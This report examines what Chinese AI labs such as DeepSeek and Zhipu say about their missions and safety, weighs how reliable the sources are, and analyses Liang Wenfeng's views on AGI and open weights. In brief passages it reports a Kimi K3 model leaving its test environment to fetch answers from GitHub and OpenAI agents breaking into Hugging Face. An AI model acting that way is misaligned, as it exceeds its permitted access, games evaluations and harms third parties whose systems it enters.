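# What Chinese Frontier AI Labs Say About Their Missions and About Safety

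## The companies and the terms of the debate

China's frontier AI developers are the companies that train the country's most capable large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Eight stand out: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a January 2026 article in The Decoder about a Stanford University analysis, put the total number of Chinese institutions with state-of-the-art models at a dozen or more, including Huawei.

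Much of the foreign interest in these companies dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems and that the company said it had built for far less money. American markets lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026). Investors were worried both by the model's quality and by DeepSeek's decision to give it away. Other Chinese developers also gave their models away. By September 2025, according to the Stanford analysis, Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken those of the American company Meta as the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

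| Company | Founder or chief | Origin | Owner or main backers | Flagship, late 2026 | Weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Hangzhou, 2023, out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | High-Flyer and Liang | V4 Pro | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, co-founder; Zhang Peng, chief executive | Beijing, 2019, out of Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong; earlier investors include Alibaba, Tencent and state-backed funds | GLM-5.3 | Yes |
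| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Beijing, 2023 | Private; investors include Alibaba and Tencent | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | Shanghai, 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong; earlier investors include Alibaba and Tencent | M3 (mid-2026) | Yes |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Hangzhou, 1999, online shopping | Publicly listed | Qwen 4 | No; many earlier Qwen models are |
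| Tencent | Pony Ma, co-founder and chief executive | Shenzhen, 1998, messaging and games | Publicly listed | Hy4 | Unconfirmed for Hy4; some earlier models are |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming, founder; Liang Rubo, chief executive | Beijing, 2012, news and short video | Private; founder, staff and outside investors | Doubao series | Main models closed, some smaller ones open (2025) |
| Baidu | Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive | Beijing, 2000, web search | Publicly listed | Ernie series | Ernie 4.5 opened in June 2025 |

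Alibaba and Tencent appear in this table both as developers and as investors in their smaller rivals. Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says both were in talks in April 2026 about DeepSeek's first outside funding. The eight companies are therefore less independent of one another than they appear. They also differ enormously in size. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Tencent's revenue is far larger.

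The flagship models change every few months. DeepSeek launched the finished V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, according to UDN's *多項測試拿第一！智譜發布GLM5.3 稱程式設計能力接近Fable 5*, and by October *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covered a smaller successor, V4.1 Flash. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, reported the current Tencent and Zhipu models and Alibaba's decision not to release its newest weights. The evidence on MiniMax is thinner because it comes from an opinion piece, Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), which lists M3 among the strongest models that anyone can download.

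### AGI, the frontier and open weights

Several of these companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for whether someone has built it, and speakers differ on how capable a system must be to count. One executive may mean a system that does most office jobs, while another may mean one that makes scientific discoveries unaided. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term.

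A frontier model is one at or near the best capability in the world at the time, so a model can lose that status without changing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model to top its own capability index since 2023 came from the United States, so the Chinese labs have no frontier models if the term covers only the top-ranked model. But the term usually covers models near the top as well, including those of the leading Chinese companies.

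An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Chinese speakers usually call such a model "open source" (*kaiyuan*, 开源), though that term has a stricter definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, also asks for the code and enough information about the training data to let others study and modify the system. Blaze Media points out that the leading Chinese developers mostly keep their data and training code private. The weights matter most for the safety debate. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can do neither for copies that other people run, and users can retrain the model to drop its refusals.

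### How far behind, and why

In the latest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Chinese open-weight models were 93 days behind the American frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached about three months earlier. The leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led among models that anyone can download.

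This figure is one researcher's calculation, and it is less reliable than it looks. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. It also leaves out any models that American labs have built but not released.

Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models between January and May 2026. DeepSeek said in April that V4 trailed the most advanced models by three to six months. CAISI tested V4 that spring and estimated the lag at about eight months.

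Much of this spread comes from the choice of test. Hindustan Times cited Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. In his view, the labs seem to be tuning their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. CAISI included two benchmarks that the labs could not have seen, which may be why its figure is high. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder questioned its finding for that reason in *China is falling behind in the AI race* (May 2026), noting that CAISI described a widening gap where the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. But Tveit Ihle's result points the same way as CAISI's and does not come from the US government. The evidence seems to support a gap of about three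 months on public tests and perhaps double that on unseen ones.

Some published estimates of the lag are larger. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026) is a projection. The same article also presents a lag of six to seven months as general, though Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it only for hacking and cyber defence.

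The gap persists in large part because of American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, above all Nvidia's. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months, so a company with fewer or weaker chips must train smaller models, wait longer for each one, and test fewer ideas. Chips for running finished models have been easier to get. *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Day, reported that by February 2026 Washington had let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales of two types meant for that purpose.

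Chinese developers are working around the shortage in several ways. They design models that need less computation. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each word or fragment of a word it produces. They have also rented computing power in other Asian countries, though the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in the autumn of 2026, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases as a result. They are also turning to Huawei's chips, which remain far weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT peaks at 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Some restricted chips may still reach them. A senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips inside mainland China, though the claim rests on that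 official's word.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means querying a rival's model on a huge scale and training one's own on the answers. Several of the Chinese labs deny it. If the accusation is true, training on American models' answers partly explains why Chinese models are so close to American ones, and American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better.

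### Safety, security and *anquan*

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to tests, safeguards and release decisions. The company promises that if testing shows a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will take certain steps before anyone can use the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Twelve companies worldwide published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, so a framework is evidence of what a company has promised but not of whether it keeps the promise.

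Chinese documents on AI safety use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. An ordinary sentence such as 我们把模型安全放在第一位 (invented here as an example) can be translated accurately as either "We put model safety first" or "We put model security first". The first suggests to an English reader that the company checks whether its model might help someone make a poison or might act outside its operators' control. The second suggests that the company guards its model against thieves and hackers. A company could do one well while neglecting the other. In official usage, *anquan* also covers political stability and the policing of what a chatbot may say.

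The context often shows which meaning the speaker intends, but sometimes both apply. Ding and Anderson reported that before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. In English, the reviews count as security because they protected other people's networks, and as safety because they protected against harm that Zhipu's own model might do.

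### Missions, safety stances and good outcomes

A mission statement is a company's public account of what it exists to do. A safety stance is its position on which harms to take seriously and what it will do or give up to prevent them. A view of a good outcome describes the world once advanced AI has arrived, with some account of how the company's own work leads there. It would have to cover who controls the systems and who only uses them, which decisions people keep, and how people make a living after machines take over their work.

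A company can be open about its mission and its safety stance without describing the future it wants. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it promised "a step closer to frontier intelligence for everyone". This is clear enough as a statement of purpose, but "for everyone" could describe a world in which every person and every government runs a powerful model of its own, or one in which everyone rents from the same few companies. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' skill in cyberattacks, and soon in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". This is part of a safety stance, but he identified only a danger to avoid there, not what he would like to see instead.

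So readers usually have to infer what a company considers a good outcome, and there are ordinary reasons for this. Companies write mission statements to attract staff and customers, and a vague promise offends nobody. They write safety statements to answer worries that regulators or the press have already raised. A detailed picture of society after AGI would commit a company to positions on politics and employment, which the government may consider its own to decide.

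The remaining evidence is what the companies do, which is open to several interpretations. Alibaba's decision to withhold the newest Qwen weights could reflect a belief that strong models are too dangerous to hand out, a response to the export rules that Beijing had proposed the month before, or simply a wish to charge for what Alibaba used to give away. An outsider cannot tell which from the decision alone. An inference about motive is stronger when a company's leader has stated a view in an interview and the company has then done something consistent with that view to its own disadvantage.

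## What the public record can and cannot show

A source can be good evidence that a company's leader said something but poor evidence that the leader meant it, or the reverse. A stock exchange filing leaves no doubt about the words, but lawyers will have gone over all of them. A founder talking to his backers in private may come closer to what he thinks, but outsiders depend on whoever leaked the text for an accurate record.

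### Kinds of source

The firmest evidence of what a company has promised is a document it publishes under its own name. DeepSeek put one on its website on 3 December 2026. It covers four risks, including loss of control (AI acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop). The business news outlet Yicai described the document in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). DeepSeek labels the document in its title as a summary (*zhaiyao*, 摘要) of the policy, so outsiders cannot hold the company to anything that appears only in the full policy.

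Filings are the best source for revenue, ownership and spending, because a listed company's directors face legal penalties for false statements. Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish filings in Hong Kong. Filings are less useful as evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers try to include every risk they can think of in a prospectus. A paragraph on dangerous AI may reflect only that practice.

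In an on-record interview, a named journalist vouches for the quotations and the speaker can object to them. Liang Wenfeng has given only two, both to the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌). He gave the first, Yu Lili's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), in the month his hedge fund gave DeepSeek its name, before the company had released any model. He gave the second in July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

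What speakers say at public events depends partly on the host, and the accuracy of the record depends on who transcribes it. Fudan University published Xue (2026), a speech to its Shanghai Forum by a MiniMax vice president, so the wording is reliable. But when Xue gives the company's goal as sharing intelligence "with global users, with everyone", he stays close to the company slogan, as most speakers do at events run by the state or a public university. AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, included leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent among its speakers. A social media account called Cyber Zen Heart produced the transcript, and English readers know it through ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The quotations therefore reach English readers indirectly, but the speakers had an audience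 who could have contradicted a false one.

Leaked memos and employees' personal posts have less authority. A memo shows what a leader wanted staff to hear, though founders often write "internal letters" (*neibu xin*, 内部信) knowing that the press will print them. A researcher's post may be the only sign of disagreement inside a lab, but it does not commit the employer, and the researcher can delete it.

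### The leaked transcript of July 2026

The longest statement of Liang's views comes from a weaker kind of source than any of these. *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that he met investors behind closed doors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, and that a record of the meeting began to circulate in China in July. In the Chinese text, the host asks the investors not to pass on figures or share recordings of the screen.

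Tencent Tech, the technology news desk of Tencent, obtained and edited one version of the remarks. Tencent had just invested in DeepSeek. Yicai reported the remarks on 23 July, citing a transcript. Reuters cited Yicai, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed the Reuters story, so a remark that appears in all three still comes from only one source.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. Bloomberg had not verified it when it published its report, which The Business Times carried as *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*. Wu (2026) annotated an English version of the Tencent text in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, but did not even vouch that the meeting took place. Spider's Web noted that some of the original Chinese posts soon disappeared, but this does not show whether the text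 is accurate, since a company might want to suppress a leak either way.

The best evidence that the transcript is genuine is indirect. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. So he very probably did meet them and say something like what the transcript records. But his frustration does not show that any particular sentence is accurate, because he could also have been frustrated at being misquoted.

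The versions also differ in what they include. The Chinese text is presented as complete, but someone has blanked out the name of a company whose openness Liang calls forced. Wu follows Tencent's arrangement of 118 remarks by topic, so readers cannot see which question Liang was answering. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, prints only selected questions and answers. It omits Liang's opening talk, which fills roughly half of the Chinese text. It also omits a remark that DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips, which may be directly relevant to American export controls.

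Readers can catch errors in several passages by comparing versions. One English version gives the size of the first funding round as 500 billion yuan, while Wu and The Low Down both give 50 billion. The error probably comes from the Chinese unit *yi* (亿), which is 100 million. Liang says 五百亿, or 500 *yi*, which is 50 billion. The larger figure cannot be right, because it comes to about $75 billion at the exchange rate in The Business Times, while the round raised $7 billion and the whole company was worth roughly $50 billion.

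Another slip in Wu's version reverses Liang's meaning by having him describe "not open-sourcing" as a concession by DeepSeek. Wu suspected a transcription error because Liang defends open models elsewhere in the same text. The Chinese text supports that suspicion, since it has only "this matter of open source" (开源这个事), with no "not".

The strangest passage, in The Low Down, is about research priorities. An investor says that a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level" is a fairly certain target. Liang agrees about "office" but says "MIS" is only a goal. In a note, Momentum Works describes Miles as DeepSeek's own software for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

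That explanation does not fit the Chinese text. The investor uses the verb *zhuishang* (追上), "to catch up with", which makes sense for a rival's product but very little for one's own training software. Liang then refers to "model Office" and "model MIS" (模型 Office, 模型MIS). The second name also appears as MILES and MILOS, a variation one would expect from speech-recognition software transcribing an unfamiliar word. Later, another investor asks whether DeepSeek's next model is meant to compete with "O4.7". Anthropic's models include Opus 4.7 and Mythos, and the exchange makes sense if Liang was saying that he thinks DeepSeek can match Opus but is unsure about Mythos. The evidence for a transcription error is strong, though only the audio could prove it. If there was an error, what looks like a remark about office work is Liang's estimate of how close DeepSeek can come to Anthropic.

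The Chinese text is an imperfect check because it also seems to contain mistakes. An investor asks whether DeepSeek will also build general intelligence (*tongyong zhineng*, 通用智能) once it has solved continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. That is an odd question to ask a company whose stated aim is AGI. Earlier, Liang put *embodied* intelligence (*jushen zhineng*, 具身智能), meaning robots, after continual learning and said that doing it first would be exhausting. In his answer to the investor, he makes the same complaint about "general" intelligence. The transcriber probably wrote "general" instead of "embodied", and The Low Down carried the error into English. Anyone quoting the passage would misstate Liang's route to AGI.

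### Audience and political limits

Even a perfect transcript would show only what Liang chose to tell people about to invest in DeepSeek. At one point he says that the government will not give him a cent. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets this as reassuring investors that DeepSeek will manage its finances soundly, but in the Chinese text Liang is explaining why DeepSeek must earn its own money when Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the old American telephone monopoly, did not have to. His statement soon stopped being true, because the funding round closed in June with money from a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

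Liang calls the replacement of Nvidia's technology a "historic mission", which officials would be glad to hear. He also says that staff rarely work overtime and control half their own time, which would appeal to recruits. He may believe all of this, but the remarks would have been useful to him even if he didn't, so they are weak evidence of his beliefs.

Companies also word their messages differently for foreigners. MiniMax's English slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone", while the Chinese (每个人的智能) is closer to "everyone's intelligence". Journalists then select for their own readers, so a reader's impression of Liang depends on which account they read. Yoon Chang-soo (윤, 2026) observed in *“인재아닌 자원 격차” ‘딥시크’ 창업자 발언 유출에 모금 중단* that American coverage of the transcript dwelt on rivalry with China, while Chinese coverage emphasised cultural differences. In Hong Kong, Feng (2026) presented the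 transcript as a story about a founder's restraint in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

Political limits are harder to see because they mostly work by removing information from the public record. In an autumn 2026 newsletter, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described Zhipu's public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu said everything on the list was already public. The list later disappeared from the company's site, where Zhipu now says future findings will appear through state databases. Chinese rules from 2025 also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public.

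These limits allow some talk of catastrophe. On 30 September 2026, Zeng Yi, director of a Beijing institute for AI safety, argued in a Communist Party newspaper aimed at officials that nobody should build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in most intellectual work) until it is certain to be controllable. So censorship alone cannot explain why a company's leader never raises the subject. But Zeng is a scientist whose job is to warn officials, while a chief executive who made the same argument would be inviting restrictions on his own product.

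### Reading silence

ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never come up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. In the Chinese text, no investor asks about them, and the greatest risk Liang names is that his staff might leave. ChinaTalk suggests that he may worry less than others about the consequences of an AI race. But a founder who does worry might keep quiet in front of investors, or have people working on the problem without telling anyone.

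DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows the risk of choosing between these explanations. Anyone who had taken the silence in May as settled indifference would not have expected the company to list loss of control among its main risks less than seven months later. Yicai opened its report by saying that DeepSeek, too, had begun to pay attention to the danger, which implies that it had not done so before. That may be right, but the publication date doesn't show when work on the policy began, and DeepSeek may have been drafting it while Liang was talking to investors.

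Silence is better evidence when the speaker has avoided a direct question, or when a company has described one part of a problem but left out a closely related part. Colville found that Moonshot had described its trouble controlling Kimi K3 during training but had not mentioned any tendency to leave the test environment to look for answers. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested the same model in an environment that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, and the model went straight to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Moonshot's omission therefore did not show that the model lacked the tendency, but it does not prove concealment either, since Moonshot may never have seen the behaviour.

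### A scale of confidence

The scale below covers only the first question, whether someone said the words.

| Confidence | What the source must have | Example | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The company published the words, or the speaker gave them to a named journalist | DeepSeek's December 2026 policy; Liang's two interviews | Exact wording, in the original language |
| Medium | A third party recorded a public event, with no known objection from the speakers | The AGI-Next transcript | Wording, after a check of key terms |
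| Low | Nobody has confirmed the text, but its versions agree and outside evidence supports it | Liang's general positions in the July 2026 transcript | Paraphrase, with a warning |
| Very low | Versions conflict, or the claim rests on one garbled passage or on silence | "MILES/office level" | A question to investigate |

Judging whether a speaker meant a statement requires separate evidence. Actions that require a sacrifice help, and so does repeating the statement to audiences who want different things. Liang defended open models to a journalist in 2024 and, if the transcript is right, to investors in 2026, and DeepSeek kept publishing its weights in between. Together, these are much better evidence of conviction than either statement alone.

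Statements by American labs need the same test. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* relayed a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, in which an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". There is little doubt that the spokesperson said this, so the quote rates high on the scale. But Anthropic was by then a listed company whose shares had just fallen below their offering price, and politicians were calling for more oversight of the labs, so it had reasons to sound responsible whatever it intended. The staff who gave the warnings were anonymous, so each warning is hard to check, and some of them may have wanted public pressure to win an argument they were losing at work. The Axios report is still harder to dismiss than a single leaked file because it cited more than two dozen sources.

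Outsiders have more ways to check American companies than Chinese ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI published its own account. Colville thinks that in China the public could not rely on either the developer or the victim to disclose such an incident, because serious incidents are reported to the authorities.

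## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng's case for AGI and open research

Liang Wenfeng has explained his pursuit of AGI at length three times, in interviews with Waves in May 2023 and July 2024 and at the investor meeting of May 2026. Nobody has confirmed the transcript of the meeting, but its main theme has some independent support. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May about his commitment to AGI. That report appeared on 18 June, a month before the transcript began to circulate.

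Liang argues, roughly, that AGI is among the hardest problems anyone can work on, and that hard problems attract the best researchers. He says solving it takes original research, which Chinese companies have mostly left to others. In his view, a company loses little by publishing that research, because rivals catch up anyway and no single company could keep most of the profit from AI. He made the point about profit explicit only in 2026, when he needed to persuade investors.

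### Curiosity and the hardest problem

When Yu Lili (于) asked in 2023 why a hedge fund would want to build large language models, Liang said that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try after finance, and that for them the question was how to do it, not why. He also wanted to test the conjecture that people may think by putting language together in their heads. If they do, a model trained on language could develop something like human intelligence. The chance to find out whether this was true excited him most.

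Liang had spent money on his curiosity before there was a market. High-Flyer stockpiled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and he told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading. He compared the rest to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people at home who are eager to play. He also said that the fund had sold its older cards second-hand for good money, so the purchase was less risky than it sounds.

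By 2026 he was giving a broader motive. In the Chinese text on Gelonghui, a financial news site, Liang opens by telling the investors that DeepSeek began out of great goodwill (*shanyi*, 善意) towards the world and a wish to make something useful to humanity. He says nobody at the company has written this vision down, and each employee may understand it a little differently. But he also describes it as a competitive advantage, because he thinks pursuing AGI unites good researchers better than chasing user numbers does. As evidence, he says that in early 2025 larger companies were fighting over chatbot users, and DeepSeek gained them without planning to. The vision would therefore be useful to Liang even if he didn't believe in it, so the chips bought in 2021 are better evidence of his motives than anything he told the investors.

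### Why China should do original research

In the July 2024 interview, Liang explained why a Chinese company should do the research itself. China "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding", he said, according to *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation. For thirty years, he argued, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software as if Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, fell from the sky. They were now treating scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as they grow, the same way. In both cases, he said, generations of researchers in mostly Western communities had done the work.

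Liang also had a practical reason for DeepSeek to work on model design itself. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones, with a factor of two from weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two from getting less out of their data. American export controls restricted buying the extra chips. Most Chinese companies were copying the design of Llama, Meta's open model, which he thought was already two generations behind in efficiency. Copying was reasonable for a company that wanted to release an app quickly, but DeepSeek wanted the strongest model its limited chips would allow, which required a more efficient design.

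The best example from that period is multi-head latent attention. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier words to avoid recalculating them, which takes up scarce memory on the chip. DeepSeek compressed these results, cutting memory use to 5–13% of what the usual method needs, according to Waves. A young researcher thought of the idea while surveying how other people had changed the attention mechanism, and a team spent months getting it to work. Nobody who built the model had come back from a job overseas, which supported Liang's claim that China did not lack talent.

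Liang said in 2024 that the problem was a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people, not a lack of capital, though he also complained about the ban on advanced chips. Two years later he blamed a shortage of computing power for almost everything. According to Gelonghui, he said it even explains the difference in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. DeepSeek then had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He believed the largest foreign models used some 800 billion parameters for each word they produced, against tens of billions in China. He would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest to train a model that size. The figure for foreign models can only be an estimate, since the leading American labs do not publish it. But his change of diagnosis makes sense, because DeepSeek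 had shown by then that it could do original work, and hardware was the remaining obstacle.

### Openness as culture and as business

Liang first defended openness in 2023, for reasons that had little to do with business. He hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. In 2024 he told Waves that "moats created by closed source are temporary", meaning barriers to competitors, and noted that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw a team that has learned how to innovate as the lasting advantage, and thought openness helps keep such a team together because researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed source, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral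 had done.

A temporary lead can still be worth a great deal. If a closed model stays ahead for only a few months, its owner can charge more during that time and then release another. So although Liang's point about secrecy shows that a lead will not last, a company could still lose money by giving it away.

Liang tried to fill this gap in 2026 with an argument about prices. According to Gelonghui, DeepSeek charges enough for a server to earn back its purchase price in about ten months. Liang calls this a sixfold profit, which is what a server would return at that rate over five years. He says other companies cannot make money by running DeepSeek's models at that price, because their costs are too high. If DeepSeek wanted to make a hundred times its costs, another company could run the same model at twenty times and still be cheaper, so openness would hurt DeepSeek. His case for open weights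 therefore depends on DeepSeek keeping its prices modest and running its own models at lower cost than anyone else.

The second condition is weaker. Liang says he would gladly help even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek would lose its cost advantage if they learned to run the models as cheaply. He expects this to be hard for them even with full instructions, because big companies have trouble organising the work and small ones lack the strength. He also thinks the market is large enough for everyone, though that is easier to believe while DeepSeek remains the cheapest.

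"Modest" also needs qualifying. In 2024 Liang said his prices were slightly above cost, but ChinaTalk cites an analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025 that put the margin on R1 at 545%, close to the sixfold figure of 2026. When an investor said at the meeting that a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that he had room to cut prices. But he saw little point, because everyone could already afford them and demand would hardly grow. By the same reasoning, he said, doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's income. If he is right about demand, he is giving up a lot of money, which is some of the better evidence that he means what he says about access. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had measured demand.

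It is less clear that all this commits DeepSeek to releasing everything. The Standard, carrying a Reuters story, reported that the company was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. The word in the Chinese text is *keneng* (可能), which can mean anything from "may" to "probably". Liang's reason is that he sees no definite benefit in closing the models, which leaves room for an exception if he later sees one. The December 2026 policy also left room for an exception, on grounds of risk.

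### Why no company keeps most of the profit

Liang calls all this restraint (*kezhi*, 克制) and supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose AI comes to account for 20% of the world's economic output, and one company tries to take 5% for itself. A second company offers the same service for 1% and wins the customers. A third accepts 0.1% and beats the second. Companies keep undercutting each other until one takes too little to survive. Liang applies this to OpenAI. He thinks it began by believing it could monopolise the market, and that it will meet challengers first in America and then in China, where companies are willing to take less.

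Liang gives investors the same reasoning. In The Low Down's transcript, he says that model companies cannot take most of the profit because so many of them compete and they differ only in time and cost. Elsewhere in the transcript, he adds user experience as a third, less fundamental difference. He expects China to end up with three or four serious developers, enough for a price war.

This is ordinary price competition, and it works if the products are nearly the same. Customers will not switch to a cheaper model that cannot do the job. Liang himself gave a counterexample in 2024. He said that Nvidia's chips contained no secrets in theory, but that the company kept a wide lead because a rival would need time to build a team and catch up with the next generation. By 2026 he thought the software side of that lead was weakening, because AI could write much of the code needed to replace Nvidia's,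 a programming language called TileLang made the job quicker, and newer chips built only for AI no longer had to stay compatible with gaming cards. But he also said that Chinese chips would have had a hard time replacing Nvidia's in a normal market, where Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's. A head start can therefore protect high profits for years if there is no outside pressure such as export controls.

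Despite this restraint, Liang expects the age of AI to produce many companies worth a trillion (he does not say in which currency), including DeepSeek, and he rules out one company taking everything. He has turned down small gains because he expects much larger ones later, and he compares the two to sesame seeds and watermelons.

### The route to AGI

In 2024 Liang said that AGI might take two, five or ten years and that DeepSeek had no agreed plan for getting there. The company was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and on language itself. By May 2026 he thought the route was fairly clear and described it to the investors as a staircase, with each step resting on the one before.

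The earlier steps toward AGI were language models and then chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Liang says in Gelonghui that chain of thought made models better than the best people at competition mathematics and programming, but reached its limit without producing AGI. The step for 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and he expects them to reach a limit too.

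Liang sees continual learning as the next obstacle after agents. He argues that a model can already outdo people if it gets complete instructions and all the background, but that nobody can provide these in real work. His example is a new employee, who needs about two months to learn how a company works. After that, the boss can say "get Xiao Wang" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him, while a model has to be told every time. Liang says a model that could spend the same two months learning could replace the employee. He admits that nobody has found a method that works, although DeepSeek has several ideas.

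The next step is AI that builds its own successor, which Liang says will be possible once a model can learn continually, because it can then do everything that people can do, including AI research. This is recursive self-improvement, though one investor used that term for continual learning and Liang did not correct him. DeepSeek is already working towards it in a small way, since the first purpose of each new model is to help the company's staff build the next one, but for now the models only assist people.

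Liang puts robots last because he expects that by then AI can do most of the work of developing them. He leaves out video generation and world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves) because he does not think either raises the limit of intelligence at this stage. He also gives images and sound a smaller role than in 2024, treating them as a component rather than one of three main bets.

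Liang's use of the term AGI shifts. He told the investors that people define it differently and that this does not matter for having it as a goal. But when one of them asked what he would want from AGI before there are robots, he said it should build the next version of the model. That is narrower than doing most intellectual work as well as people do, and potentially much more consequential. Asked how long AGI would take, he gave no new date. He said Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, and that this would still not be AGI.

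One investor asked whether such a gradual process had a tipping point. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," Liang replied, in The Low Down's translation, because AI can speed up AI research. Both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab takes twelve months to build a model, and that each model cuts the time needed to build the next by a tenth. The second model would take just under eleven months and the tenth less than five, so the pace would more than double without a sudden jump at any step.

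If each model really did cut the time needed for the next by another tenth, all future versions together would take no more than ten years, however many there were. Something would have to slow the process down for the change to be as long and gradual as Liang expects. A shortage of chips could do this. Liang calls computing power his main constraint, but in the transcript he does not connect it to the pace of development.

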